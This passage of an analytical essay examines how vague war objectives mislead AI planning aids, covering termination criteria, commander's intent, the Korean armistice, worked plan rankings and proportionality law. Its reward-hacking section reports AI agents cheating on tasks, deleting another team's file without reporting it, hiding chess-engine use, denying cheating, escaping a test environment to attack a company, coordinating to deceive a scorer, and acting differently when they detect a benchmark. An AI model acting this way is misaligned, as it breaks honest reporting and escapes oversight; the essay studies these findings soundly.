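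People can also ask about guidance they find unclear. NATO makes this a formal step, and the commander's first planning guidance should cover the issues to clarify with the headquarters above. In many armies, subordinates also brief their plan back to the commander before they act, which exposes misunderstandings that neither side knew to ask about. A language model can ask questions if its instructions allow it, but COA-GPT was designed to produce plans at once and leave the user to notice what was wrong with them. A model that does ask can only raise gaps it detects, and it needs someone with the authority to answer.

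Of these three supports, the ability to ask is probably the easiest to restore. A headquarters can require the planning aid to list its questions and assumptions before it ranks anything, and to describe in plain words the situation its top-ranked plan would leave behind. The commander can then check that description against the intent, much as they would check a human subordinate's briefing. Making up for shared training and unstated limits takes more written guidance, which will always leave some things out.

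### Rewriting "end the border war quickly"

Suppose a neighbour's army has crossed a border river and occupied a valley with two towns. The government tells its armed forces to "end the border war quickly". Giving up the valley tonight would satisfy the instruction, so the government has to specify which endings it would accept. The head of government might approve three termination criteria:

1. No foreign troops remain on the national side of the pre-war border, and no foreign artillery remains within 30 km of it on the other side. Monitors from a named third country confirm both.
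2. The neighbour's president and its military chief have both signed a ceasefire that names the monitors and sets out what happens after a violation.
3. For 60 consecutive days after the signing, the monitors have access to every crossing point and record no attack across the border.

Two people with the same evidence should agree on whether each criterion has been met. The first rules out a ceasefire that leaves the neighbour in the valley, and its 30 km zone keeps most ordinary field artillery out of range of the towns. The second requires the agreement of the people who can order the army to stop. The third tests whether they meant it. Its 60-day period is a guess, and a government that planned to rearm and attack again could wait that long, so the artillery zone and the response to violations have to guard against a later attack.

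Speed changes from a criterion to a preference. Among plans that people expect to meet all three criteria, those that finish earlier rank higher. The government would still have to decide how much extra risk or loss it would accept to finish a month sooner.

The military end state could then be one sentence: "The army holds the pre-war border, civil authorities run both towns, and the neighbour could not retake the valley without weeks of preparation that monitors would see." This omits the signatures because the commander cannot deliver them, and it assumes that a third country will send monitors. NATO tells planners to identify separately the conditions that success requires but the commander cannot influence. If a planning aid relied on such conditions without listing them, its plans would look better than they are.

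The commander's intent might read:

> We are fighting to get the neighbour's army out of the valley on terms its leaders will sign and keep. We will first halt its advance and cut its supply road, then hold our positions while negotiators offer it a monitored withdrawal. I accept a slower recovery of the two towns if that keeps the fighting within 30 km of the border. I do not accept attacks on the neighbour's leaders, or on its water and power supplies, even if they would end the fighting sooner. We will have done our part when we hold the old border firmly enough for the government to meet its conditions for ending the war.

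These five sentences cover NATO's minimum. They also contain two decisions that neither an officer nor a model could have inferred from the original instruction. The commander would rather contain the war than retake the towns early, and some targets stay forbidden whatever attacking them would gain. The planning aid should also receive the second decision as a separate limit, because a model given it only in prose may treat it as one consideration among several.

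The intent does not specify how many casualties would justify abandoning the supply road, or what the planner should do if the neighbour's president agrees to withdraw and its generals refuse. A human subordinate would probably ask about casualties but might not think to ask about a split between the president and the generals.

### End states that do not stay fixed

In the example, the government knows what it wants before the operation begins. Kendrick (2018), in *Vice Versa*, argues that this is rare. Civilian leaders facing a crisis usually want to examine several approaches, with the likely results and costs of each, before they commit to an outcome. Military planners, by contrast, work towards a single course of action for an already defined mission. Kendrick thinks the two groups first need a more basic conversation, in which the commander is one adviser among several.

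Kendrick mainly criticizes the concept of a military end state. He argues that it suits a single operation, which can finish in military terms, for instance when a force has taken a port. A policy seldom finishes that way, because keeping what an operation has gained takes continuing effort, which political leaders reduce over years as its importance declines. Kendrick thinks the concept has distorted how officers understand the link between fighting and policy, because it implies a finishing line and a handover to somebody else. He also points out that the joint manuals of the time relied on the term throughout without defining it.

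The 2020 edition of JP 5-0 partly addresses this criticism by allowing objectives to guide certain long-running campaign plans in place of an end state. End states are still useful, since a force needs to know when its own task is complete. But the criticism does mean that a planning aid should not treat "end state reached" as "war ended", and that the 60-day test in the border example belongs in the government's criteria even though it continues after the last battle.

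Aims also change during a war. NATO holds that a change in political objectives always requires planners to adjust the plan or write a new one, and that commanders should keep checking whether the end state and termination criteria are still valid and attainable. A human staff learns of a change of aim from many sources, including the news, but a planning aid works from whatever objective was last entered, so someone must be responsible for replacing it.

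### Korea, 1950 to 1953

The Korean War illustrates both problems. In June 1950 the United Nations Security Council called on UN members to help South Korea repel the North's invasion. By October, after the landing at Inchon had broken the North Korean army, the United States and its allies were trying to unify the whole country. China then entered the war and drove them back. By the spring of 1951 the United States had largely returned to the first aim and was ready to settle near the 38th parallel, where the war had started.

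Armistice talks opened in July 1951. The negotiators agreed on an agenda that month and on a provisional ceasefire line in November. By May 1952 they had settled most of the arrangements for supervising the truce, and the only major question left was what to do with prisoners of war.

The United States had not decided this question before the talks began. Its early instructions to the negotiators dealt mainly with how to exchange prisoners, not with whether a prisoner could refuse to go home. In early 1952 President Truman decided that the UN side would send nobody back by force. China and North Korea demanded the return of every prisoner and cited the 1949 Geneva Convention, which requires states to repatriate prisoners without delay once active hostilities end. The talks stalled after the UN side questioned its prisoners in April and reported that only about 70,000 would go back willingly,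 far fewer than it had led the other side to expect.

The two sides signed the armistice on 27 July 1953, more than a year after the prisoner question had become the last serious obstacle. The front line had moved little since the talks began, but the fighting had killed and wounded very many people on both sides. The agreement let prisoners who refused repatriation pass into the custody of a commission of neutral states.

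Setting the criteria late explains only part of the delay. Truman had a serious moral reason for his rule, because the Western Allies had forcibly returned Soviet citizens after the Second World War, many of whom ended up in labour camps. The Communist governments could also have accepted the rule sooner. Stalin seems to have been content for the war to continue, and the deadlock eased after he died in March 1953. If Truman had announced his position in July 1951, China might have rejected it just as firmly.

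But deciding late narrowed the bargaining range after both sides had begun to negotiate, and it allowed the UN side to raise expectations about prisoner numbers that it then could not meet. A planning aid working in November 1951 from criteria about the ceasefire line and its supervision would have predicted an early end to the war. It could have forecast the line accurately and still been badly wrong about when the war would end, because its objective omitted the condition that prolonged the war.

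### Coherent drafts at US Forces Japan

Truman had to choose between two things he valued when he decided about the prisoners, and no amount of information about the front could have settled that choice. Planners at the headquarters of US Forces Japan met the same difficulty in peacetime when they began to use language models. Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner there, describes the experience in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*. His team was working on a campaign plan to transform the command. On classified networks, the planners mainly used Maven with a Claude Sonnet model, and they also tried Ask Sage, which gives access to models from several companies.

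The planners asked the models to help define the command's roles, missions and functions. The command has to keep forces ready, manage the alliance with Japan, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time and under different authorities. Each draft was well organised and defensible but failed somewhere, usually by making one role serve another when nobody had decided that it should. Because drafts took little effort, the planners could produce several and look for where each one failed.

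They recommended none of them and instead advised the commander to accept that the command had three distinct roles, each with its own priorities. This slightly complicates Denzel's own argument that a campaign succeeds by ranking its objectives, and that only a commander can impose that ranking, through commander's intent. The commander in this case declined to rank the roles. But it mattered that he made this choice openly, rather than accepting one already built into a tidy draft.

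Denzel's larger worry is that staffs will treat a good-looking draft as if it were a decision, which he has seen happen. Models tend to produce evenly weighted objectives and balanced lists of tasks. Before language models, writing a coherent plan took so long that planners had to dwell on its conflicts. Now a plan can be ready to brief before anyone has resolved those conflicts. He recommends giving the commander several drafts with an analysis of where each fails.

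His account comes from one headquarters and doesn't compare the AI-aided plans with plans the staff wrote unaided. He acknowledges that staffs produced balanced, noncommittal plans long before AI. He also argues that better data or tighter prompts cannot fix the problem, but that is only partly true. A model cannot decide what the commander values most, but once the commander has decided, the prompt can include that decision and the model can plan accordingly. In the border example, a draft that promised both to retake the towns quickly and to keep the war contained would look complete, even if it didn't establish which aim had priority. The third sentence of the intent sets that priority.

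### Whether faster AI makes intent matter more

Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, reaches a similar conclusion about intent from a different prediction. He expects AI to control military operations entirely after 2030, at least in the early engagements that decide a war, and he thinks any country that keeps people in the loop will lose. His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person), which he expects by 2035 at the latest. War would then move too fast for human thought, and commander's intent, together with military education, would become decisive. He concludes that officers will need a deeper understanding of war, even though machines will do the fighting.

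The reasoning has some force even for someone who doubts the timetable. Intent works between people partly because they can correct a misunderstanding before it does much damage. The faster a system moves from instruction to action, the fewer chances people have to correct it, and the more depends on the original wording. Lacey's evidence for speed is about targeting. He credits Maven with a fivefold increase and the addition of Claude with a further tenfold increase, and he counts more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days.

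Governments take days or months to decide whether to accept terms, so there is usually time to revise termination criteria even when there is no time to review each strike. A military that fought without people would still have little reason to exclude them from decisions about the war's aims. But fast operations could rule out some ways of ending the war before anyone reconsiders them, for instance by killing the officials who could have signed a ceasefire.

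Denzel draws the opposite practical lesson from AI's speed and thinks commanders and staffs should spend the time it saves on the choices it cannot make. This is compatible with Lacey's view if they make those choices before the fighting starts. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, similarly proposes that commanders prepare in advance for systems that act on their own predictions. They would decide how confident a system must be before it acts, test it under stress and install automatic cut-offs, because predictive systems can be deceived and opposing ones could drive a crisis out of control. In the border war, a cut-off could halt all new strikes when the neighbour's president offered to withdraw, until the government had compared the offer with its three criteria.

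## How "end the conflict quickly" selects the wrong plan

Turning "end the border war quickly" into usable guidance took three termination criteria and a five-sentence statement of intent. A planning aid given only the objective "end the conflict quickly" can still rank plans if it has an estimate of when each would stop the fighting. The top-ranked plan will depend on what counts as an end, which fighting counts, and which losses the ranking ignores.

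### What the words leave open

"End" may mean a pause in the fighting or a settlement. Shooting can stop within days and leave the dispute unresolved, as happened with Iran in June 2025, while a settlement needs terms that both sides will keep. Developers have a practical reason to prefer a pause as the objective, because a simulator can detect the day units stop firing, whereas it takes months or years to learn whether a peace holds.

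The word "end" also doesn't specify who has to give way. A government that accepts every enemy demand has ended the conflict. Herodotus tells how King Croesus asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) use the story in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* to show how long commanders have wanted foresight. It is also an early case of a result that fitted its description but ruined the person who had asked for it.

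The objective must define which hostilities count as part of "the conflict". In the border war, the neighbour could withdraw its army but keep arming a militia in the valley, or attack the power company's computers from its own capital. A planning aid that counted only battles between the two armies would treat either outcome as peace. Even the three criteria written for that war have this gap. They exclude "foreign troops", a term that doesn't cover a locally recruited militia, and they rely on monitors at the crossing points, who would not see a cyberattack. The software might also count the entry of the neighbour's ally as a separate conflict. A plan that provoked the ally could then still score well for shortening the original one.

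The objective "end the conflict quickly" measures only duration, so the planning aid would accept any number of casualties or wrecked cities to end the war one day sooner. It would also score a day of siege the same as a day of mass bombing.

"Quickly" also does not specify how to compare plans when the length of the war is uncertain. Suppose one plan has a 90 percent chance of ending the war in 10 days and a 10 percent chance of ending it in 1,000, while another always takes 60 days. The first plan has a shorter most likely length, 10 days, but a longer average, 109 days. It is more likely to end the war within a month, at 90 percent against zero, but less likely to end it within three months, at 90 percent against 100.

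### Four plans for one war

In this example, which uses invented figures, a government at war with a nuclear-armed enemy has four plans. It can concede what the enemy demands, launch one massive strike on the enemy's forces and command posts, apply steady military pressure while negotiators offer terms, or freeze the current front line without a settlement.

| Plan | Days to ceasefire | Chance of renewed war | Aims met | Risk of nuclear use |
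|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 7 | 30% | 0% | near 0 |
| Massive strike | 20 | 40% | 60% | 4% |
| Pressure with talks | 90 | 15% | 55% | 0.5% |
| Freeze the front | 30 | 60% | 20% | near 0 |

If the objective is the fewest days to a ceasefire, the planning aid recommends conceding.

Someone will notice this and add a requirement that any plan must meet at least half of the government's aims. That rules out conceding and freezing, and the massive strike is then chosen because it ends the conflict in 20 days, while pressure with talks takes 90. The strike carries eight times the nuclear risk of pressure with talks and is far more likely to lead to another war, but neither risk is part of the comparison. Adjusting the requirement doesn't help, because the strike is the fastest qualifying plan at any threshold from 1 to 60 percent of the aims.

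The next repair is to count the days of a renewed war, multiplied by the chance that it happens:

expected days of war = days to ceasefire + (chance of renewed war × length of renewed war)

If a renewed war would last 300 days, the strike scores 20 + 0.40 × 300 = 140 and pressure with talks scores 90 + 0.15 × 300 = 135. Lower is better, so pressure with talks wins. The requirement about aims is still necessary, because without it conceding would score 7 + 0.30 × 300 = 97 and come first again. Conceding would keep beating pressure with talks unless the renewed war counted for more than about 553 days.

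If the renewed war would last only 200 days, the strike scores 100 and pressure with talks scores 120, so the strike again ranks first. The two plans tie when 20 + 0.40 × L = 90 + 0.15 × L, which gives a length L of 280 days. Staff cannot know how long a war that has not started would last, yet changing their guess from nine months to ten would change their recommendation from the strike to pressure with talks.

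If the objective instead rejects any plan with more than a 1 percent risk of nuclear use, it rules out the strike, and pressure with talks is the only remaining plan that meets half of the aims. The length of a renewed war no longer affects the choice. The strike's 4 percent risk is also a guess, but the strike would qualify only if that guess were at least four times the true risk. If the risk under pressure with talks were 2 percent, no plan would qualify, and the government would have to decide what to give up.

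The nuclear limit does not correct a weak definition of "end". If the government keeps the limit but asks for only 20 percent of its aims and goes back to counting days to a ceasefire, freezing the front then ranks first at 30 days, even though it has the highest chance of renewed war in the table.

| Objective | Plan ranked first |
|---|---|
| Fewest days to a ceasefire | Concede |
| Fewest days, at least 50% of aims | Massive strike |
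| Fewest days, at least 20% of aims, nuclear risk at most 1% | Freeze the front |
| Fewest expected days of war, at least 50% of aims, renewed war of 300 days | Pressure with talks, 135 to 140 |
| The same, with a renewed war of 200 days | Massive strike, 100 to 120 |
| Fewest expected days of war, at least 50% of aims, nuclear risk at most 1% | Pressure with talks, for any length of renewed war |

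Each of the four plans ranks first under at least one of these six objectives, and an official could defend any of the objectives as a fair reading of "end the conflict quickly". The estimates for each plan were the same under every objective. None of the objectives includes civilian deaths, which the law limits separately through the rule of proportionality in attack.

### How the failures would look in a plan

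Conceding ranks first when the objective gives no value to what the government is fighting for. A planning aid is unlikely to label such a plan "surrender". It might describe a phased withdrawal or a confidence-building measure in which its own side's concessions come early and have dates, while the enemy's are vague or missing. Smaller concessions are harder to notice. A plan might hand over one town in the first week to bring the ceasefire forward by three days, and a summary that reports only the expected ceasefire date would not mention the town. Conceding may not even bring peace, since an enemy that gets what it demanded can come back for more. The example therefore gives the plan a 30 percent chance of renewed war.

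The massive strike makes the war short but carries a small chance of catastrophe. Nobody uses a nuclear weapon in 96 cases out of 100, so the plan looks excellent when judged by its most likely result. A staff that ran it through 20 simulations would have a 44 percent chance of seeing no nuclear use, even if the simulator had the risk exactly right.

Adding a penalty for nuclear use may not change which plan the planning aid selects. Take the case in which a renewed war lasts 200 days, where the strike scores 100 days and pressure with talks scores 120. If nuclear use counts as 365 days of war, it adds 14.6 days to the strike's score and 1.8 to the score for pressure with talks, so the strike still has the lower score. The order changes only when nuclear use counts for more than about 571 days. The planning aid would therefore accept a 4 percent risk of nuclear war to save a few weeks, even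 with a one-year penalty that might look heavy to the person entering it. Reviewers should be suspicious of a plan that reports only average or most likely results. They should also look for steps that work only if the enemy holds back, such as an attack on headquarters that also control its nuclear forces.

The timeline of a plan that relies on a ceasefire likely to collapse tends to stop on the day of the ceasefire. The plan assigns no troops, monitors or money to the weeks afterwards, and it leaves both armies in a position to attack. Freezing the front is an example. Counting renewed war exposes the problem only if that war is assumed to last at least about 133 days, because freezing the front otherwise still gives fewer expected days of conflict than pressure with talks.

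The strike can also kill the people whose agreement would end the war. Suppose it is equally likely to kill the enemy's president and military chief or to leave both alive. If they survive, they can order their forces to stop, and the chance of renewed war is 20 percent. If they die, rival commanders fight on or start again later, and the chance is 60 percent. The average is the strike's 40 percent chance of renewed war. A modified strike that spared both leaders would take 30 days instead of 20, so an objective that counts days to a ceasefire favours the original strike. If a renewed war would last 300 days, sparing the leaders cuts the expected days of war from 140 to 90, although the nuclear risk may be no lower.

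A written plan with this failure would put leaders and communications near the top of the target list, then include a step such as "enemy resistance collapses". It would list a ceasefire without naming anyone responsible for it. A simulator can encourage this mistake if it ends the run when a command centre is destroyed, as happens in the simulator used to test the Chinese air-attack planner IFPV.

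Finally, a small change in an estimated probability can change the ranking. With a renewed war of 300 days, pressure with talks leads the strike by only five days. Lowering the strike's chance of renewed war from 40 percent to 38 reduces its score to 134 and puts it first, but no method of forecasting wars is precise enough to distinguish those two probabilities.

Probasco and colleagues explain why better software won't soon change this. They cite a 2022 review which found that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational combat models had ever been adequately validated. Forecasters can predict the weather reliably for only a week or so, although it follows well-understood physical laws and instruments measure it constantly. Human decisions follow no such laws, and others can observe people's thinking only through what they say and do. There are also few past cases to learn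 from. Probasco and colleagues put the number at hundreds at most for an event such as an uprising. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published a summary of this work, adds that where data on war are scarce, traditional intelligence analysis can be more valuable because it draws on a richer understanding of the context.

When a plan's ranking depends on a guess, the output is usually a single ranked list with close scores and no ranges. The written explanation may not reveal the guess. Probasco and colleagues report that language models sometimes invent justifications that match what the user expects and do not reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could cite alliance unity to justify the pressure-with-talks plan when that plan came first only because somebody had entered 300 instead of 270. Probasco and colleagues suggest displaying such estimates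 as a record of past cases. Instead of a bare "40 percent", the screen would show how often fighting resumed after ceasefires with similar terms and how many ceasefires the record covers.

### Would a capable model infer what was meant?

People who ask for a quick end to a war do not mean surrender, and a good language model is trained on enough writing about wars to pick this up. Given the four plans and only the phrase "end the conflict quickly", a current model would probably reject conceding, and it might well point out the nuclear risk of the strike without being asked. So the objection that capable models will infer what the phrase leaves out is partly right, especially about the crudest failure, choosing to concede.

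This argument is weaker where a formula ranks the plans, as in IFPV. If a developer left nuclear risk out of the formula, the ranking would not account for it, even if a language model understood the government's wishes.

The objection also assumes that the government has an intention to infer. The choice between the strike and pressure with talks depends on how much nuclear risk the government will accept and how bad it considers a second war. If ministers have never discussed either question, the model cannot infer their answer from "end the conflict quickly" and can only supply its own. Truman had not yet made his rule on prisoners of war in November 1951, so even a clever reader of American instructions could not have inferred it then.

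Even when the intention is clear and a model understands it, the model may not act on it. The best evidence comes from tests of reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. This is close to the definition of a misspecified objective, except that it describes the behavior of the agent exploiting the objective.

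The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, and the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

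In one run, the agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Its instruction did not mention other people's work, much as "end the conflict quickly" does not mention the government's aims.

These figures partly support the objection. The best models now rarely cheat on such tasks, so capable agents do not inevitably exploit every gap in an instruction. But the worst model cheats almost 80 times as often as the best, so a headquarters that had to change models could no longer count on its instructions being interpreted as it intended.

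### Misunderstanding or cheating

Testers may count some honest misreadings of instructions as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess against a very strong program. The prompt described the task as a test of "your ability to play chess" and said that only a win would score. The computer also had a chess engine, software that plays far better than any person. The model used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed this in its final output.

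Hoang then linked the phrase to a short definition of ability as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. With the definition, the model played five games without using the engine and lost them all. After trying 41 versions of the prompt, Hoang found that replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" was enough to reduce engine use to one game in ten. Hoang concludes that testers should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking one, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.

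The test was small, but its result counts against the objection on either interpretation. Either a very capable model failed to infer what most people would have understood, or it understood the phrase and used the engine anyway, in which case inference was not enough. Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, adds that a user has to know before asking that the AI will do what was meant. Hoang could try dozens of wordings because it was quick to check after each game whether the model had used the engine, but a government cannot repeat a war to test different wordings.

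The scoring rule probably mattered as well. The model almost always lost when it played unaided, so honest play earned almost nothing. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues) describes an earlier chess experiment in which OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often hacked the game without prompting, while older models did so only after being told that normal play would not work. The paper suggests that reasoning models may resort to hacking when a problem is difficult. A planning aid would be in a similar position if it were ordered to end a war in ten days and no acceptable plan could do so.

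Explicit prohibitions reduce the behaviour without eliminating it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports the security company Dreadnode's tests of 22 models on cybersecurity problems. Telling the models not to cheat, with penalties and a list of forbidden methods, cut the cheating rate from about a third to under a tenth. Four models cheated more under the strictest prompt, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's computers. A list of forbidden targets could have the same weakness, since it rules out only the shortcuts its writers thought of.

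A user cannot count on the model to admit this, either. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that all five models it tested on cyber tasks cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

### What cheating rates say about military planning

Gray Swan's benchmark covers ordinary tasks, not military campaigns. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. An incident Faisal recounts fits that view. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board about how to deceive the automatic scorer. Still, a model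 might be more careful with a war plan than with a storage area, and a staff would review the plan more closely. The benchmark cannot show whether this added care and review would outweigh the tendency to cheat.

Cheating rates also vary with the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from a different set of tasks, with average cheating rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5, two models that Gray Swan rates as equal. In one scenario, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. If that result holds up, a planning aid might follow the intent of its instructions in a labelled exercise but only their literal wording in real use.

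In planning systems with several agents, one agent's unacceptable plan may also influence the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. These agents were not planning wars, but Thunderforge and IFPV are also designed to have several agents work on the same plans. In such systems, agents could copy a plan that reached an early ceasefire by an unacceptable route, even after a checker had rejected it.

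A low cheating rate would not protect the government from a poorly specified objective. A model cheats when it violates the intent of its task. If the government asks for the fastest plan that meets half of its aims, the massive strike is the correct answer, and a model that never cheats would rank it first.

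## Proportionality as a limit on ending a war fast

The massive strike can rank first even if no one has counted the civilians it would kill. Even if ministers accepted its nuclear risk, the law of armed conflict would restrict how their forces carried it out. The rule of proportionality in attack, set out in Article 51(5)(b) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

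The proportionality rule covers attacks on lawful targets. Deliberately attacking civilians or purely civilian buildings is illegal under the separate rule of distinction, whatever the advantage. Article 57 requires planners and commanders to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, refrain from attacks they expect to be disproportionate, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that it would be. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

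The United States has not ratified the protocol. But Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude in their study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that the rule is also customary law and applies in both international and civil wars.

### Proportionality of the whole war

The term "proportionality" also refers to a rule about going to war. The law and ethics of resorting to force require a government to consider whether its cause justifies the harm of the war as a whole, and one side can meet that test while the other fails it. Proportionality in attack applies to each attack and binds both sides equally. A country resisting conquest may have a cause worth many thousands of deaths, but its gunners still may not level an apartment block full of people to kill one radio operator. The invader's forces can carry out a proportionate attack even though their war is illegal.

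Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records a 2016 meeting where about 20 military, government and academic experts from 16 countries discussed the rule. They rejected the idea that the proportionality of the whole war, or the total damage of a campaign, could change whether a particular attack was proportionate. The experts spoke in a personal capacity, and the report does not set out the ICRC's legal position.

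### The argument that a shorter war is more humane

The Union army issued the Lieber Code in 1863, during the American Civil War. Its author, the jurist Francis Lieber, wrote in Article 29 that "the more vigorously wars are pursued, the better it is for humanity", and added that "sharp wars are brief". Dilbeck (2016), in *What is a Just War?*, suggests this was Lieber's core assumption about just warfare. According to *Sharp Wars are Brief*, a paper on his idea of necessity, Lieber thought the goal of war was a return to peace and that too many rules risked prolonging the fighting.

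The argument for ending a war quickly has merit because civilians die throughout a long war, from hunger, disease and the collapse of hospitals as well as from weapons. If a war kills ten civilians a day, an attack that kills 500 and ends it 60 days early saves a net 100 lives. A commander who refused to carry out the attack would kill fewer people, but the war's total death toll would be higher.

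*Sharp Wars are Brief* nevertheless calls it a horrible argument, because people can use it against almost any regulation of war, sensible or not. Someone could defend poison gas or killing prisoners the same way. Both sides can also use it at once, since each may believe that a little more severity would bring its own victory. And severity may not shorten the war, for instance when a commitment problem prevents a settlement.

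Lieber himself accepted limits that held even when breaking them might end a war sooner. Under Article 16 of his code, military necessity does not justify cruelty, including torture and suffering inflicted for revenge. Emerging Civil War's *War Is Hell, But Even Hell Has Rules* (2026) places the code somewhere between the approaches of two Union generals, the restrained McClellan and the harsher Pope.

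Modern US doctrine also combines speed with a legal condition. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, updated in July 2023, defines military necessity as the principle that justifies "all measures needed to defeat the enemy as quickly and efficiently as possible", provided that the law of war does not prohibit them. LSU Law's *Application of basic Law of Armed Combat (LOAC) principles*, a summary table, has almost the same wording and the same condition. A prompt containing only the first half of the definition would give the planning aid an official-sounding objective without the legal limit.

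Some German lawyers and officers once held that military necessity could override the law, a doctrine called *Kriegsraison*. After the Second World War, German generals argued before an American tribunal that necessity justified reprisal killings of civilians. According to Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, the judges rejected this argument. They accepted that an army may seek victory "with the least possible expenditure of time, life, and money", but only subject to the laws of war.

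### Whether "this shortens the war" is a military advantage

A commander could accept the rule and still argue that an early peace counts as the advantage and outweighs the civilian deaths. Whether that argument holds depends on the meaning of "concrete", "direct" and "military", which the protocol does not define.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol limits military advantage to gaining ground and to destroying or weakening the enemy's armed forces. The advantage should also be substantial and relatively close, so a planner should disregard benefits that would appear only in the long term. The British manual similarly excludes a "pious hope" that an attack might eventually improve the military situation.

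The United States has taken a broader view. Its official report on the 1991 Gulf War linked military advantage to "the full context of a war strategy", not only to tactical gains. Ten states that joined the protocol, including Britain, France and Germany, declared that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of its parts. The standard example is from 1944, when the Allies bombed bridges and airfields around the Pas de Calais to make Germany expect a landing there. Each raid achieved little on its own, but together they helped protect the landing in Normandy.

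Lawyers disagree about how far "as a whole" extends. Noam Neuman, an Israeli military lawyer, has argued that it can cover the military campaign to which the attack belongs. Others reply that the phrase covers only a finite operation, because a planner who can count the benefits of an entire war can justify nearly anything. The treaty of the International Criminal Court adds "overall" before "military advantage" when it defines the corresponding war crime, and some scholars take this as support for the broader view. The ICRC said during the negotiations on the court that the word could not change existing law.

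The experts at the 2016 meeting accepted effects across a whole theatre of war, provided they were military. According to Gisel, their discussion suggests the following answers, though some experts disagreed on individual points.

| Claimed advantage | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The enemy loses weapons it would have used later in the war | Yes |
| A series of attacks wins control of the air | Yes, judged across the series |
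| The attack will make an enemy unit surrender | Yes, if the commander reasonably believes it |
| Power cuts will lower civilian morale and weaken the war effort | No |
| The enemy government will agree to negotiate | No |
| The war will end sooner | Only through a specific military effect |

The last answer follows from some experts' warning that victory, if counted as an advantage in itself, would seem to outweigh any civilian harm. Even under the broader view, the planner therefore has to identify what a particular attack contributes to victory. An attack on a missile factory may shorten the war, but the advantage to weigh is the missiles the enemy will not have.

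Uncertainty also reduces the advantage. If there is a 50 percent chance that an enemy commander is in a building, the attacker may count some of the value of killing him, but less than if his presence were confirmed. Some experts thought that a huge but extremely unlikely advantage should not count at all. An early peace is often an advantage of this kind, because it depends on a decision the enemy has yet to make.

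### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The atomic bombings of Japan are the best-known case of the short-war argument. On 9 August 1945, the day of the second bombing, President Truman told Americans that he had used the bomb "to shorten the agony of war". The two bombs killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year, most of them civilians. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

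In a 1947 article, Henry Stimson, Truman's secretary of war, defended the decision to use the atomic bomb against Japan. He wrote that advisers had told him an invasion might cause over a million casualties among American forces alone. Other defenders also count the Japanese who would have died in an invasion and the people dying every month under Japanese occupation elsewhere in Asia.

Some critics dispute the forecast. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the bombs or an invasion, though historians have since questioned how it reached that conclusion. The Soviet Union also declared war on Japan on 8 August, which makes it hard to tell how much the bombs contributed to the surrender. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that killing innocent people as a means to an end is murder, whatever the forecast. She also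 blamed the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender for making the choice seem to be between the bombs and an invasion. If she was right about the demand, changing the termination criteria could have saved more lives than choosing the fastest way to meet them.

The protocol did not exist in 1945, although a Tokyo court held in 1963 that the bombings had violated the law of the time. Under today's rule, a planner could count the destruction of the army headquarters in Hiroshima and the arms factories in Nagasaki as military advantage, but not the shock to Japan's government. A defender of the bombings might reply that the surrender of several million soldiers is as much a military advantage as the surrender of one unit. But a commander can often predict what an encircled unit will do, whereas Japan's surrender depended on a divided cabinet and an emperor. Accepting the defender's argument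 would also mean counting victory itself as the advantage, and the rule would then prohibit almost nothing. The protocol also forbids treating a whole city as one target when the military objectives in it are clearly separate.

### Why a weight on civilian deaths is not enough

A developer who wants a planning aid to respect proportionality may be tempted to add civilian deaths to its scoring function:

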